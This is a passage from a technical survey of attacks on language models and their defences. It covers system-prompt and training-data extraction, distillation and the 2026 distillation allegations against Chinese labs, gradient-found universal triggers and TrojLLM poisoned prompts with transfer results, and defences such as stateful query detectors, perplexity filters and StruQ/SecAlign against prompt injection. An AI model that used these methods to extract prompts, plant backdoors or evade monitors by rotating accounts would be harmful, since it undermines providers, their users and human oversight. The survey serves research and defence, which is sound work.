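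Later, Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that 20 log-probabilities from a single query reveal the number format a model uses for its scores. GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and Moitra that an attacker can learn any "low-rank" language model in polynomial time from suitable queries. The proof covers only this restricted class of models and describes how the work grows with their size, so it doesn't show that copying a commercial model this way would be practical.

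### System prompts and training data

Zhou and colleagues also describe PLeak, which automatically searches for queries that make a model repeat its system prompt. Frontier models often resist a single direct request, so the AI agent in *Just Ask* (2026) develops its own questioning strategies and learns from what worked. Its targets include coding assistants, whose prompts set out their identity, safety rules and working procedures.

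An attacker who extracts a plausible prompt still has to work out whether the model made it up. *Just Ask* checks whether separate extractions agree, and reports one case where two versions used different wording but contained the same instructions. Agreement is good evidence, though a model could make the same mistake each time. Success rates from older studies may also overstate how well extraction works on current products. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) finds that extraction works less well on longer and more structured prompts, such as those that define tools, and when the attacker sees only part of the output.

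Extracted training data is easier to check if the attacker already has the original, which they usually wouldn't for private data such as emails. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) compared the output of four commercial models with published books and found near-verbatim passages from all four models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced them without a jailbreak. In most cases, the models reproduced at least part of the first chapter, then often diverged from the book. The experiment recovered the most text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the paper doesn't conclude that this model memorised more than the others, since it tested only a few books with particular settings. Extraction also understates memorisation, because a model may have stored passages that the attack fails to recover.

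### Training a copy on collected answers

Copying a model's behaviour requires no special interface settings. The attacker sends many questions to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. A publicist could copy a film site's classifier by collecting its labels for several thousand reviews and training an open model to predict them. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes one such attack, Model Leeching, which trained RoBERTa-large on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers for one task.

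*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) collected 40,000 texts of 512 tokens each from two open teacher models and used them to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The students' accuracy was 2.4% and 3.1% below their teachers', and their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 18.5% and 21.0% higher. The students started from a capable model, so the small gap in accuracy doesn't show how much they learned from the teachers. At the GPT-6 Astra prices quoted earlier, 40,000 texts of this length, or about 20 million output tokens, would cost about $1,000, excluding reasoning.

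Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that instead of querying the teacher, a developer can buy conversations other people have had with it, which is harder for the provider to stop.

### Allegations of large-scale distillation

In 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models (Semafor, *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026). It repeated the accusation in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, the letter describes Chinese companies using "third-party routers" to get around access restrictions. Google DeepMind also reported theft of intellectual property from its systems that month but did not name anyone.

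In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax conducted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating its terms of service. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, in a letter that Reuters saw, and by September it was accusing seven laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary, attributes 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign. US government agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies on 8 September.

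When Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* appeared in February, the three companies in Anthropic's first statement had not responded publicly. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* in June. In the same article, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calls the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the US agencies on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the ministry as calling the claims groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. Computer Weekly reports that many people have accused the American laboratories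 of training on other people's data without permission.

There is independent evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports the findings. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary of the same review, mentions papers by researchers at Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan that used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. These documents confirm the practice, but not the accusers' claims about fraudulent accounts, the number of exchanges or who was behind them. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic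 restrict using their models' output to develop competing models.

Outsiders could test some of the claims by examining the accused companies' models. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares a model with an earlier one from the same family to see whose answers it has come to favour, but warns that the ancestry of modern models is already badly tangled. A preliminary test in *Poster* (2026) uses the provider's query logs, so the auditor would depend on evidence from the accuser. A third method looks for watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a provider hides in its model's text. In *WoE Wrote It?*, a detector found the teacher's watermark in about 80% of the students' texts and wrongly flagged just over 1% of texts from students whose teachers had none. The method works only if the provider added the watermark before the copying began.

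### What a copy shares with the original

Distillation doesn't recover a model's weights, although Mint quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying that China is "in effect, stealing the weights" of the best American models. The students in *WoE Wrote It?* even had a different architecture from their teachers, which divide their computation among many specialised sub-networks. A copy learns mainly what the collected answers cover. NDTV reports that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

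Anthropic warns that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a student can't learn to refuse requests from teacher answers that include no refusals, and any filters the provider runs around its model stay on the provider's servers. But the student may have had safety training before the copying began, so its safety has to be measured.

A copy may not share the original's weaknesses either. Suppose the publicist's copy agrees with the film site's classifier on 98% of ordinary reviews. The original might still misjudge nearly every review that starts with a particular nonsense phrase, and the copy might not, because no such review was in its training data. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes that fidelity, unlike accuracy, requires a copy to match the original even on adversarial inputs. The publicist can use the copy as a surrogate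 for developing attacks, but would still have to test them on the film site.

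## Comparison with white-box attacks and the role of transfer

A publicist who has trained a copy of the film site's classifier has the copy's weights, so they can calculate gradients, which make the search for a trigger much faster. But the trigger helps the publicist only if it also works on the original classifier. The success of an attack on a model other than the one it was made for is called transfer.

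### Ranking 150,000 replacements at once

Wallace and colleagues used gradients to find their universal triggers. To make a classifier call positive reviews negative, they started with the trigger "the the the" and put it in front of every review in a batch. They calculated the loss, a number that falls as the classifier assigns a higher probability to "negative". A backward pass, which works from the output back to the input, gave the gradient of the loss at each trigger position.

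Let $e_i$ be the vector of the token now in position $i$, $e'$ the vector of a possible replacement, and $g_i$ the gradient at that position, averaged over the batch. The replacement changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta_i(e') \approx (e' - e_i)^{\top} g_i$$

and the most promising token is the one with the lowest value. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and three positions, there are 150,000 single replacements. One backward pass supplies the gradients for all three positions, and each replacement then takes only one short multiplication of vectors.

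The method builds on HotFlip, an attack that its inventors tested mainly on character-level models. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that, without the gradient, the attacker would have to run the model once for every possible swap. An attacker with only query access has this problem. Testing all 150,000 replacements on a batch of 32 reviews would take 4.8 million queries for one round of the search, or about $81,600 at the 1.7 cents per query estimated earlier. TrojLLM's policy network avoids testing every token by learning which ones to propose, but the learning also takes queries.

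A white-box attacker still has to test some candidates. Wallace and colleagues keep the best few for each position and use beam search, ranking the partial triggers by their actual loss on the batch. If they kept 20 candidates per position and one partial trigger at a time, a round would take 60 tests on 32 reviews, or 1,920 evaluations, which is 2,500 times fewer than testing everything. They repeat the process until the trigger stops changing. To flip predictions from negative to positive instead, they found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which reduced the classifier's accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

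### Why the ranking is only approximate

A gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current token's vector, which accurately predicts the effect of a very small move. Swapping in another token requires a larger move, and the slope may change over that distance, so the prediction may be inaccurate.

Suppose each token's vector is a single number $e$, and the loss is $L(e) = (e-1)^2 + 1$. The current token is at 0, where the loss is 2 and the slope is −2. Two replacements are available:

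| Replacement | Position | Loss predicted from the slope | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | −4 | 5 |

The gradient ranks B first because B is further in the downhill direction. But the loss is lowest at A and then rises so much that B is worse than the token it would replace.

The estimate for each position also assumes that the tokens in the other two stay the same, so two replacements that each look good may not work together. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes the method's nonsensical phrases to this separate updating, and describes a later method that generates all the words of a trigger jointly. The phrases are probably also nonsensical because Wallace and colleagues' objective doesn't reward fluent text.

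Beam search corrects some of these errors. If the gradient ranks a bad token highly, a few evaluations on real reviews expose it. But a good token that the gradient ranks too low is never tested, so the attacker won't know about it. Wallace and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent, another way of using the gradient, but it took longer to settle on a trigger.

To preserve the sentence's meaning, HotFlip's word-level version accepts a replacement only if its vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original word's vector. This should also make the estimates more reliable, because it tends to keep the jumps short.

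### TrojLLM and four white-box methods

Xue and colleagues compare TrojLLM with four methods that need white-box access. UAA uses Wallace and colleagues' universal triggers. BToP plants a Trojan in a model's weights and works with discrete prompts. PPT uses gradient descent to tune a poisoned soft prompt without changing the weights, while BadPrompt tunes a soft prompt and changes the weights too. TrojLLM's figures are for SST-2.

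| Method | Victim model | Prompt | Examples used | Trigger tokens | ACC (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAA | Bi-LSTM | none | 60,613 | 3 | 89.60 | 48.50 |
| BToP | RoBERTa-large | discrete | 512 | 3 | 85.50 | 33.40 |
| PPT | RoBERTa-large | soft | 60,613 | 1 | 92.08 | 100.00 |
| BadPrompt | RoBERTa-large | soft | 32 | more than 3 | 92.00 | 97.10 |
| TrojLLM | RoBERTa-large | discrete | 32 | 1 | 93.68 | 96.65 |

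TrojLLM comes within half a percentage point of BadPrompt's ASR with a shorter trigger and the same number of examples. On a test set of 1,800 sentences, an ASR near 97% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. PPT reached an ASR of 100%, but it used about 1,900 times as much data.

The methods differ in more than access, so it would be wrong to conclude that gradients add almost nothing. A four-token discrete prompt holds about 62 bits of information, while a soft prompt of the same length, with vectors of 1,024 numbers, gives the attacker 4,096 numbers to adjust. PPT and BadPrompt therefore have far more room for a Trojan, and BadPrompt can also use the weights, which should help them whatever search method they use. TrojLLM has an advantage on film reviews that is also unrelated to access, because its trigger can be a word of praise.

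The methods also threaten different people. A developer who uses a model through an ordinary text interface can paste in TrojLLM's prompt but can't load a soft prompt, which is a set of vectors. PPT therefore works only on victims who run the model and accept a soft prompt from someone else. BadPrompt and BToP work only on victims who accept altered weights.

The figures for the older methods probably come from the original papers, since Xue and colleagues describe reimplementing three other attacks but not these four. The UAA row seems to combine two separate results. Its ACC and ASR match Wallace and colleagues' test on a classifier built on ELMo, an older language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context. This classifier had an accuracy of 89.6%, and a trigger of one four-character word made it label 48.5% of positive reviews negative. The three-word trigger made a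 different classifier label 70.9% of positive reviews negative. The 60,613 examples are presumably the classifier's training data, because Wallace and colleagues searched for their triggers on a separate development set.

Accuracy is also hard to compare because the table doesn't include each victim model's accuracy before the attack. For TrojLLM, Xue and colleagues report elsewhere that clean and poisoned prompts of the same length both scored 93.7% on RoBERTa-large. On Llama 2 and GPT-3, when the search had access to probabilities, the poisoned prompts scored 1.5 and 1.6 points lower than clean ones, respectively.

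To measure the gradient's contribution, one would keep everything else the same. For example, Wallace and colleagues' method could search for a one-token trigger on RoBERTa-large, using TrojLLM's prompt seed and its 32 examples. If it found a trigger as good as TrojLLM's, the two searches would differ only in the queries and computation they needed. This is plausible for a one-token trigger because an attacker with enough queries can test every token.

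### Transfer between classifiers

A gradient from one model helps in attacking another only if the two make similar mistakes. Wallace and colleagues tested this on SNLI, a language-inference dataset with the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral. They averaged the gradients of two classifiers, ESIM and DA, to find triggers, which were single words placed before the second sentence. They tried these triggers on a third classifier, DA-ELMo, which they had not used in the search. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the triggers.

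| Correct label | Trigger | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | none | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | sleeping | 6.06 | 15.84 | 28.86 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |

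On entailment pairs, the triggers worked as well on DA-ELMo as on the two classifiers used to find them. Some of these errors may be reasonable, because a reader who saw "nobody" in front of "a man is outdoors" might take it as a clumsy denial and answer "contradiction". "Championship" was almost as effective even though it has no negative meaning, so it is better evidence of a weakness.

Wallace and colleagues connect the triggers with known biases in SNLI. If a word occurs mostly in pairs with one label, a classifier can learn to rely on that word instead of comparing the sentences. All three classifiers learned from SNLI and may have learned the same shortcuts, which would make triggers transfer between them unusually easily. The publicist's copy has a similar advantage if it learned from the film site's answers, but an unrelated open model may lack it.

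Transfer was less consistent in a test on question answering, where the trigger had to make a model give a fixed wrong answer. A trigger for "who" questions succeeded on 48.3% of them with BiDAF, the model used in the search. It succeeded on 21.9% with QANet, which has a different architecture, 15.4% with a model that also takes characters as input, and 4.2% with one that uses ELMo. Searching on several models at once raised these three rates to 28.9%, 33.5% and 7.3%, but lowered BiDAF's to 34.4%. An attacker who can't query the victim may accept the lower rate on BiDAF, since it is only a surrogate.

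A trigger can also succeed more often on a model it was not made for. One trigger for "why" questions had a success rate of 31.6% on BiDAF, the surrogate, and 49.7% on the model with ELMo. The success rate on the surrogate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the success rate on other models.

### TrojLLM on smaller and larger models

TrojLLM attackers could avoid paying for millions of queries by searching on an open model, if the prompt and trigger they found also worked on a commercial one. Xue and colleagues moved complete prompt-trigger pairs from one model to another and averaged the results over five runs. A pair made on RoBERTa-large had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.65% on that model and 91.9% on the smaller RoBERTa-distil. A pair made on RoBERTa-base had an ASR of 98.34% on that model and 98.71% on RoBERTa-large.

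They conclude that attacks made on smaller models keep or increase their ASR on larger ones, while attacks made on larger models lose some of it on smaller ones. The increase in their example is only 0.37 points, which is too small to be evidence that transfer raises ASR. On RoBERTa-large, the pair made on the smaller model reached 98.71%, while the pair made on RoBERTa-large itself reached 96.65%. Searching directly on the victim evidently didn't find the best available attack, and a search on a surrogate, which took less compute, did slightly better, at least by ASR.

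These examples all come from one family of models, which share much of their design and training, so they give little indication of whether triggers would transfer between RoBERTa and GPT-4. A trigger such as " great" may also transfer without the two models sharing any hidden weakness, because any model that understands English will associate it with a favourable review. A better test would be to move neutral triggers such as "Keep" and "Join" between unrelated models.

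Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested transfer across a wider gap between surrogate and victim. They used white-box attacks on small models that process computer code to make adversarial examples, then tried these on large language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their preliminary experiments suggest that the attacks are effective. Keeping a large model's weights secret therefore does not guarantee its safety from an attacker who calculates gradients on a small one.

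### Sentences written by one model and tested on another

Xu and colleagues tested how PromptAttack transfers between GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in both directions. In the first test, GPT-3.5 wrote the altered sentences using the few-shot ensemble. The table gives the ASR in per cent, rounded to one decimal place.

| Model under attack | Average | SST-2 | QNLI | QQP | RTE | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
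|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.3 | 75.2 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 36.1 | 46.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 64.9 | 89.8 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 44.1 | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| Llama2-13B | 73.8 | 87.3 | 85.4 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 |

The sentences misled both Llama 2 models more often than they misled GPT-3.5. This is not very surprising, because PromptAttack's request contains no information about GPT-3.5's weaknesses. Only the choice among the nine edits depends on the model under attack.

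For the same reason, these results don't show what an attacker could do without queries. Xu and colleagues tried all nine versions of each sentence on the new victim and counted a success if any of them misled it. An attacker who had to submit one untested version would succeed less often. The attack transfers only as a set of candidates, and the attacker still needs several queries to find one that works.

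Because the same model wrote every adversarial sentence, the test supports Xu and colleagues' view that GPT-3.5 is more robust than Llama 2. They also tried the sentences on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that they had fine-tuned for each task. The average ASR was 36.89% on BERT and 34.26% on RoBERTa, lower than on any of the three larger models. They attribute this to the fine-tuning, since the larger models had only a prompt describing the task.

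Sentences that Llama2-7B wrote without demonstrations of the edits had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 38.15% on GPT-3.5, compared with 42.54% for sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote in the same way. An attacker could therefore write the candidates with a small open model and use the paid service only to check them, with a success rate about a tenth lower.

The result for Llama2-13B in this direction is unusable. Xu and colleagues list an average of 63.20% for sentences transferred from Llama2-7B, but this is also their average for the direct attack on Llama2-13B. The figures for all six test sets are identical to two decimal places:

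| | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched | RTE | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack on Llama2-13B | 70.44 | 48.73 | 69.94 | 72.06 | 39.63 | 78.41 |
| Listed as transfer from Llama2-7B | 70.44 | 48.73 | 69.94 | 72.06 | 39.63 | 78.41 |

Two sets of sentences from different models would almost never produce this match by chance. Someone probably copied the direct results into the transfer table. The reverse is also possible, in which case the direct results for this model would be wrong. The repetition is in both the 2023 preprint and the published version.

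### Whether attackers and auditors need gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers rarely need gradients. Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an evaluator who can only send queries will miss failures. These claims are compatible because an attacker can stop at the first input that works, while an auditor wants to know whether any such inputs exist and how bad they are.

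Suppose that a model fails on a share $p$ of the inputs from which an auditor draws at random. The probability that $n$ queries reveal no failure at all is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If one input in a million causes a failure, 100,000 random queries, which would cost $1,700 at the earlier price, have about a 90% chance of finding no failures. An auditor can do better by following the model's feedback, as an attacker would, but this works only if the answers reveal partial progress. A model with a three-token Trojan trigger may behave normally until all three tokens are present. With a vocabulary of 50,000, even the 12.3 million queries estimated for a TrojLLM search would cover only about one ten-millionth of the possible triggers.

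Access to the weights improves an auditor's chances of finding a trigger but doesn't guarantee success. Even a gradient search needs a slope to follow, and a trigger that has no effect until it is complete may not provide one. Weights also allow remedies that query access doesn't, such as the further training that Kandpal and colleagues used to weaken a backdoor.

Experiments from 2025 support both positions. In the comparison search by Zhang, Ding and colleagues, prompt injection on GPT-4o worked almost as well with text alone as with log-probabilities. But on images, the smallest Qwen model resisted nearly every search that used comparisons and almost none that used log-probabilities. An auditor who saw only text would have ranked this model the most robust of the ten, although it was one of the easiest to mislead. Log-probabilities still count as query access, so this doesn't test gradients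 directly, but it shows that a low success rate may reflect poor feedback rather than a robust model.

The 2026 attack on Jev also supports the view that attackers can manage without gradients. Its universal suffixes cost $27, so few attackers would steal the weights to avoid that expense. The attack would cost much more on a more expensive model that returned only text, which would make a surrogate more attractive.

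The word "gradients" is ambiguous in this dispute when attackers use surrogates. An attacker may calculate no gradients on the victim but thousands on an open model, as in the 2026 attack on retrieval systems. Jain and colleagues class such attacks as black-box, so some of the black-box studies in their survey describe attackers who use gradients. The survey also covers only peer-reviewed research, and 58 of the 65 studies involve images or video. It shows which attacks researchers have chosen to study, and these may be quite different from the attacks people carry out.

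Transfer and universal triggers also give auditors a reason to use gradients even if most attackers don't, because one person with the weights can find a string such as "zoning tapping fiennes" that everyone else can use. If an auditor finds the string first, the developer has a chance to fix the model.

A white-box attacker can also send queries, so their best attack is at least as strong as a query-only attacker's. A particular gradient-based method, such as BToP with its attack success rate of 33.4%, can still do worse than a particular black-box one. An auditor who declares a model safe after one failed gradient search makes the same mistake as one who relies on a few thousand queries. It is sounder to try both kinds of attack and report the strongest result.

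A poisoned prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so even complete access to them would not reveal it. To find such a Trojan on the film site, the auditor needs the site's prompt, and then has to either test it with a range of possible triggers or replace it with a clean one and compare the answers.

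## Detecting and limiting attacks by query

An attacker who searches by query needs informative answers, enough queries, a search that goes unnoticed, and a finished input that works when it reaches the target. A defence can block any of these conditions. Liao and colleagues divide defences into those that prevent attacks and those that detect them, and they list the balance between robustness and usability as an open problem. This balance is difficult because ordinary customers also want detailed answers, many queries and a classifier that accepts unusual text.

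### Less informative answers

A provider can withhold probabilities, round them or add noise. Suppose a service rounds to the nearest 0.1. If a synonym raises the probability of "positive" by 0.01, the rounded figure changes only about one time in ten. A word-by-word search therefore misses most small improvements but still detects large ones, such as a jump from 0.10 to 0.30.

An attacker can average noise away by sending the same text repeatedly. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and two versions of a review differ by $\delta$, telling them apart at two standard errors takes about

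$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

queries for each version. With $\sigma = 0.05$, a difference of 0.02 takes 50 queries per version, while a difference of 0.2 takes one. The provider can prevent this kind of averaging by always adding the same noise to the same text.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) write in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that a defender can easily stop attacks that rely on probabilities by truncating the probabilities or adding noise to them. But the attacker may switch to a method that doesn't need probabilities, such as asking the model to compare two inputs. TrojLLM hardly needs them. In tests by Xue and colleagues, withholding probabilities lowered its average attack success rate (ASR) on four models by 1.2 percentage points. It also lowered the accuracy of clean prompts by 1.2 points, from 91.1% to 89.9%, so an honest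 developer searching for a good prompt lost as much as the attacker.

The benefit is larger when an attack needs exact numbers. After OpenAI and Google restricted using logit bias together with log-probabilities, Carlini and colleagues' attack on a model's last layer needed about 15 times as many queries per score.

Most of the newest commercial models no longer return token probabilities, which also affects customers who used them for their own purposes. A film site might have sent every review with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 to a human reader. Customers can also lose a defence. *DualSentinel* (2026) describes a detector for triggered backdoors and prompt injections that tracks the entropy of each token the model writes,

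$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of the word $v$ at step $t$. When an attack forces the model to produce a fixed text, the entropy stays unusually low and steady. The detector then gives the model a flipped version of the task and confirms the attack only if the same pattern appears. The paper reports almost no false positives, but a customer can't run this check on an interface that returns only text. It also suits long answers better than labels, since a classifier's one-word answer often has low entropy when nothing is wrong.

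### Limits on queries and accounts

Commercial rate limits mainly restrict traffic and are too loose to stop most searches. At the lowest usage tier for GPT-6 Astra, an attacker could send about 2,000 500-token queries per minute. At that rate, the 12.3 million queries estimated for a full TrojLLM search would take just over four days, so the estimated price of $209,000 is a much bigger obstacle than the rate limit.

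A stricter limit per account would slow an attacker who uses only one, but it would also affect a film site that classifies thousands of reviews a day. Attackers can also get around the limit by opening more accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to three Chinese laboratories came from about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 each on average. A TrojLLM search spread over as many accounts would need only about 510 queries from each. Stronger identity checks make extra accounts more expensive, but they reduce honest customers' privacy and exclude people who lack the right documents.

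The provider and the film site see different parts of the traffic. The provider sees all the site's reviews as coming from one customer, the site itself, so only the site can notice that a single visitor has submitted 150 of them. If the publicist instead rebuilds the site's classifier in their own account, only the provider can notice.

### Recognising a search by its near-copies

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed examining sequences of queries, because attacks on image classifiers tend to use many very similar queries. A stateful detector stores earlier queries so that it can compare new ones with them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design, in which a feature extractor first converts each query into a form that is easy to compare. If the query's similarity to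 any stored query exceeds a threshold, the service rejects it or bans the account.

Suppose the publicist runs the earlier word-by-word search on "A dull, clumsy and tiresome film", trying 50 replacements for each adjective, which takes 151 queries including the original. The film site measures the similarity of two texts as the share of the six positions where they have the same word, and counts anything above 0.8 as a match. Visitors can also produce a match by correcting a typing error and resubmitting a review, so the site acts only when a new text matches ten stored ones.

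| Query | Text | Closest stored text | Matches in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dull, clumsy and tiresome film | none | 0 |
| 2 | A slow, clumsy and tiresome film | 5 of 6 words | 1 |
| 3 | A drab, clumsy and tiresome film | 5 of 6 words | 2 |
| 11 | A flat, clumsy and tiresome film | 5 of 6 words | 10 |
| 52 | A slow, ungainly and tiresome film | 5 of 6 words | 1 |

Each text is a short opinion that an honest visitor might hold, so a filter that checked reviews one at a time would have no basis for rejecting any of them. The stateful detector stops the search at query 11, with 140 queries left. If it did not, the count would fall back to one at query 52, when the publicist starts on the second adjective and most of the stored texts differ from the new one by two words.

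The detector has to keep its record of past queries after it catches one. *Blacklight* (2020) criticises the 2019 system for resetting after every query it catches, which it did because checking similarity took a lot of computation. In this example, a detector that reset would reject one query in eleven and answer the rest. Blacklight instead turns small sections of each image into short codes, called hashes, and looks for overlaps in a database of hashes from all users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off* reports that such defences have cut the success rate of strong attacks on image classifiers to as low as 0%, but Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight by modifying a known attack.

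Innocent queries can look alike too. Lee and colleagues cite frames from a security camera, and a film site may receive "Great film, loved it!" hundreds of times. Their method therefore adds a second check on the classifier's probabilities. An attacker bases each query on earlier answers, so the probabilities for those queries are related over time, unlike those for unrelated visitors' queries. The provider can run this check even if it never shows the probabilities to customers.

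In tests on images, the method detected up to 100% of attack sequences and wrongly flagged at most 6% of innocent ones, compared with 42% for an earlier system. Even 6% may be too many, because if one sequence in 10,000 were an attack and the same rate held for ordinary traffic, the service would flag about 600 innocent sequences for every attack.

Comparing words position by position also misses paraphrases. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, a method for detecting repeated attempts to extract a system prompt, even when the wording changes. AdvGuard links queries by meaning and classifies the resulting graph.

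Detectors for language models can also analyse requests from several accounts together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines a stateful defence as one that tracks a user under a stable identifier, and notes that attackers may rotate accounts to avoid it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) groups related requests from different accounts and sends the most suspicious ones to a second monitor, which judges whether they form one coordinated attack. This caught misuse earlier than monitoring conversations separately, but it worked much less well when background traffic was a hundred times the attack traffic than when it was ten times. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that when attackers could retry from accounts the service couldn't link, none of ten policies stopped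 them without blocking too many legitimate requests.

### Attacks that leave little to detect

PromptAttack sends the victim model at most ten versions of a sentence to classify, the original and nine rewrites. The tenth can match no more than nine stored texts, so the film site's rule would never trigger. Lowering the limit to five would catch some of these attacks, but it would also flag visitors who revise a review several times. Paraphrases may also fall below the similarity threshold. The nine requests for rewrites are easier to recognise because each asks for a sentence that should get a different label, but the attacker can send those requests to another model.

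An attack prepared on a surrogate model may reach the victim as a single query, leaving no earlier queries to compare it with. A universal trigger is reused across otherwise unrelated reviews, so a detector could look for an unusual string that recurs in them. This might catch a long suffix, but not a common word such as "great".

A TrojLLM search on a paid service would be easy to notice. With the settings assumed earlier, each stage tests 96,000 prompts on the same 32 examples, so every example would appear 96,000 times per stage. But the first stage is an ordinary search for an accurate prompt, and an honest developer would send the same queries, so the provider would need other evidence before banning the account. An attacker who runs the search on their own computer sends the provider no queries.

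### Filtering, rewording and training

Some defences try to make the finished input fail. One kind of filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)^{-1/n}$$

A ten-token review in which every token has a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. If one of those tokens has a probability of 0.0001 instead, the perplexity doubles to 20. In a review of 100 tokens, the same change raises it only to 10.7. Perplexity therefore works best for detecting long strings of nonsense or short texts that contain an unlikely token.

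*Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) tested prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers. The prompts looked more natural than random ones, but a character-level perplexity filter still flagged most of them. Such a filter would probably miss a trigger like "great", a normal word in a review. A strict filter would also reject slang, unusual names and reviews in other languages.

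Rewording the input before classification could remove misspellings, random handles and smileys. It might also disable triggers that depend on exact word order, like the suffixes that worked on Jev until the researchers shuffled the words. However, it adds a model call for every review and can change what the review means. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the original review joked that robbery might be the only way for a film-maker to pay for his next project. GPT-3.5, asked for a misleading sentence, wrote that his ski mask "may provide the necessary means" to finance it. The insult is much weaker, and GPT-3.5 changed its label from negative to positive. An ordinary rewording step could also lose a joke in this way.

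Developers with access to the weights can train a model on altered inputs. Xu and colleagues tested PromptAttack's sentences on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with and without such training. The average ASR fell by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points on BERT and by about half a point on RoBERTa. Their results include several ties and two increases, although they write that the trained models always had a lower ASR. In one of the increases, the ASR of QQP sentences written by Llama2-7B rose from 23.70% to 25.36% on RoBERTa.

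Training has worked better against ordinary prompt injection. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares it with defences that only change the prompt. StruQ trains a model to answer the user's original instruction when the text contains an injected one. SecAlign also shows the model the wrong answer and trains it to prefer the right one. The table gives the ASR in per cent for Llama3-8B on a task in which the injected instruction leads to a phishing message. The simple attack only adds an instruction to the text, while the combined attack uses several tricks.

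| Defence | Simple attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 100.0 |
| Reminder to follow the original instruction | 71.0 | 100.0 |
| Original instruction repeated after the text | 18.6 | 99.6 |
| StruQ | 0.8 | 39.4 |
| SecAlign | 0.0 | 0.0 |

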